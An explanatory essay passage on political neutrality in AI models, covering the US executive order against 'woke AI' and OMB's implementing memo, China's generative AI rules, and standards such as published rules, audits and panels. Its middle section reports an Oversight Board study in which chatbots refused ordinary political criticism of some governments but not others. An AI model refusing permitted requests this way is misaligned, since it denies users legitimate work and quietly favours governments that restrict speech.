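In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke" is a mostly critical term for left-wing attitudes to race, sex and similar subjects. The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and to show "ideological neutrality". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order aims to keep out models with "ideological biases or social agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

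On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-26-04 to explain how to apply the order. Its truth-seeking requirement is a standard of accuracy, under which models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (quoted in GovExec, 2025). GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes ideological neutrality as a requirement that a model work as a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build political or ideological judgements into it, although a user may prompt for them. Because this rule covers only intentional judgements, it largely requires neutrality of aim.

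However, the memorandum also directs suppliers to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Measuring a model's answers can't show what its developers intended, since a model can acquire a slant in training that nobody wanted. The result also depends on the test. Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing the AI model that grades the answers could move a score by 11 points, which could determine whether a supplier met a contract's threshold.

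The information suppliers must provide varies with their role, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Agencies had to review existing contracts, modify those that didn't comply and update internal procedures by 11 March 2026. A supplier that breaks the new terms could lose its contract. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences, but says agencies should still check how well those models match the principles before using them.

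On 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the memorandum on to the officials who write the department's contracts. The letter is evidence that agencies are turning the principles into paperwork, but not that any agency has rejected a model over a slanted answer. The hard decisions will come when an agency and a supplier disagree about whether an answer is slanted.

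### China's rules and criticism across borders

China requires AI companies to take a political stance. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values", a list of values that the Communist Party promotes. Their systems must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. A chatbot that made equally strong cases for and against Communist Party rule would be even-handed by Anthropic's test but would probably break these rules.

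No model could satisfy both China's rules and OpenAI's on every subject. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 document about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, the approved reply describes the protests, the massacre and the censorship that followed, and a reply that changes the subject is a violation. The American order is much narrower than the Chinese measures, because it covers only what the federal government buys and leaves people free to use other models.

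One government's restrictions may nevertheless influence the answers chatbots give in other countries. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board put seven requests for political criticism to ten commercial models, including ones from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The requests were in English and from a user in Australia, and included writing critical pamphlets and limericks and giving reasons to join a protest. As a group, the models were much more likely to criticise authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude, for instance, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles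 III but not against Thailand's king or China's leader.

Seven requests are too few to rank the models, but the overall comparison is informative because the task stayed the same while the target changed. A model might have good reason to warn someone in Bangkok that insulting the king is a crime, but it has much less reason to warn a protester in Brisbane. Even if the models were consistently following a rule against criticism that is illegal in the target's own country, that rule would favour every government that bans criticism.

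The board couldn't determine the cause. It suggested that models may have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies may have weighed the legal and commercial risks. A study published in *Nature* in May supports the first possibility. American researchers found that when asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. State control of the press could still influence them, because developers train models on what the press publishes.

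### Choosing a standard before enforcing it

To enforce neutrality, an authority must choose a version of it, and people who prefer another version can fairly call that choice partisan. The American order shows the difficulty because it names one side's ideas as an example of ideology. Suppose a federal agency asks a model to summarise a report which finds that women received fewer promotions than equally qualified men. One official may think truth-seeking requires the summary to include this finding, while another may think including it promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier afraid of losing its contract has a reason to train its model to omit such findings, even if the order does not require that. A later government could create the same problem by naming nationalism or religious conservatism instead.

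Companies must also choose a version of neutrality, however capable their models become. OpenAI writes that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about ethics and values. Governments raise another concern because they are often the subject of the text being summarised. A ministry that sets the standard for summaries of its own record is in the same position as Eastmere council judging complaints about the shelter.

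The best reply is that public bodies have to buy something, and if a contract sets no standard, the agency accepts whatever the supplier chose, which is no more neutral. A benefits office can reasonably reject a chatbot that tells claimants how to vote. Calling that censorship would be odd, since the supplier can still sell the chatbot to everyone else.

This reply justifies having a standard, but some standards are easier to defend than others. If Eastmere's contract said that the summariser "must not promote homelessness activism", staff could treat any mention of the 38 occupied beds as a breach. The contract could instead require every summary of a vote to give the result, the date it takes effect and the main objection from each side. People could still argue about which objection was the main one, but this version describes the work the council needs, names neither side as the problem,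 and lets a resident check a summary against the newspaper report. An agency can also require equal treatment in paired tests, like Rickman's with men and women, without listing the ideas it dislikes.

### Rules, audits, panels and choice

Published rules give people something definite to criticise. OpenAI argues that they help outsiders tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that any change to the rules has to be explicit. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany considers Anthropic's document a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability, even though many parts are broad principles. He thinks it could have been more transparent, however. Rules also depend on their examples for clarity. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult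 cases. This matters for neutrality, which consists largely of such cases.

AI companies can publish their rules without giving outsiders a vote on them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its rules, and staff from several departments approve the final version after considering public feedback. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who must approve changes to it.

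OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow its rules, so somebody has to check what they do. The Oversight Board's results would have surprised anyone who had read only OpenAI's 2025 document, which forbids avoiding a topic "solely because it is sensitive or controversial". Outside audits are particularly useful because both companies otherwise grade their models mainly with other models of their own. But auditors choose a standard as well. Anthropic released its paired test in the hope that the industry would adopt shared standards. Shared standards would stop companies from picking whichever test makes them look best, but would give whoever writes the shared test a lot of influence. Auditors can limit their own influence by publishing the answers they collected, so that people who define neutrality differently can rescore them.

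Panels drawn from opposing sides share the authority to decide what is neutral. Suppose Eastmere appoints six supporters and six opponents of the closure, who vote in line with the imagined survey of the town. Summary A gets five votes from supporters and two from opponents. Summary B, which mentioned the occupied beds and the distance to the next shelter, gets two and five. Summary C, the first three facts of the report, gets four from each. If a summary needs seven of the twelve votes, all three pass, even though most opponents consider A unfair and most supporters consider B unfair. If it needs four votes from each side, only Summary C passes.

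The panel would do better to judge general instructions and a sample of summaries than every summary, and it should not vote on whether the building failed its inspections. Its membership also depends on who appoints it. The council might choose landlords and taxpayers but nobody who sleeps at Dock Street. Reserving places for the people most affected would help, though somebody would still have to decide who they are.

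If people can choose between systems that differ, and know how they differ, there is no need for one official version of neutrality. OpenAI relies partly on this choice when it gives developers broad freedom, trusting that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users will be less competitive. That is reasonable for a novelist, who can replace an unsatisfactory writing assistant the same day. Choice helps the protester in Brisbane less if the leading models all give guarded answers about the same governments. It does not help a person whose case a housing officer reads in summary, because the officer's employer chose the software. That person needs a right to see the summary and to have someone outside the council correct it.
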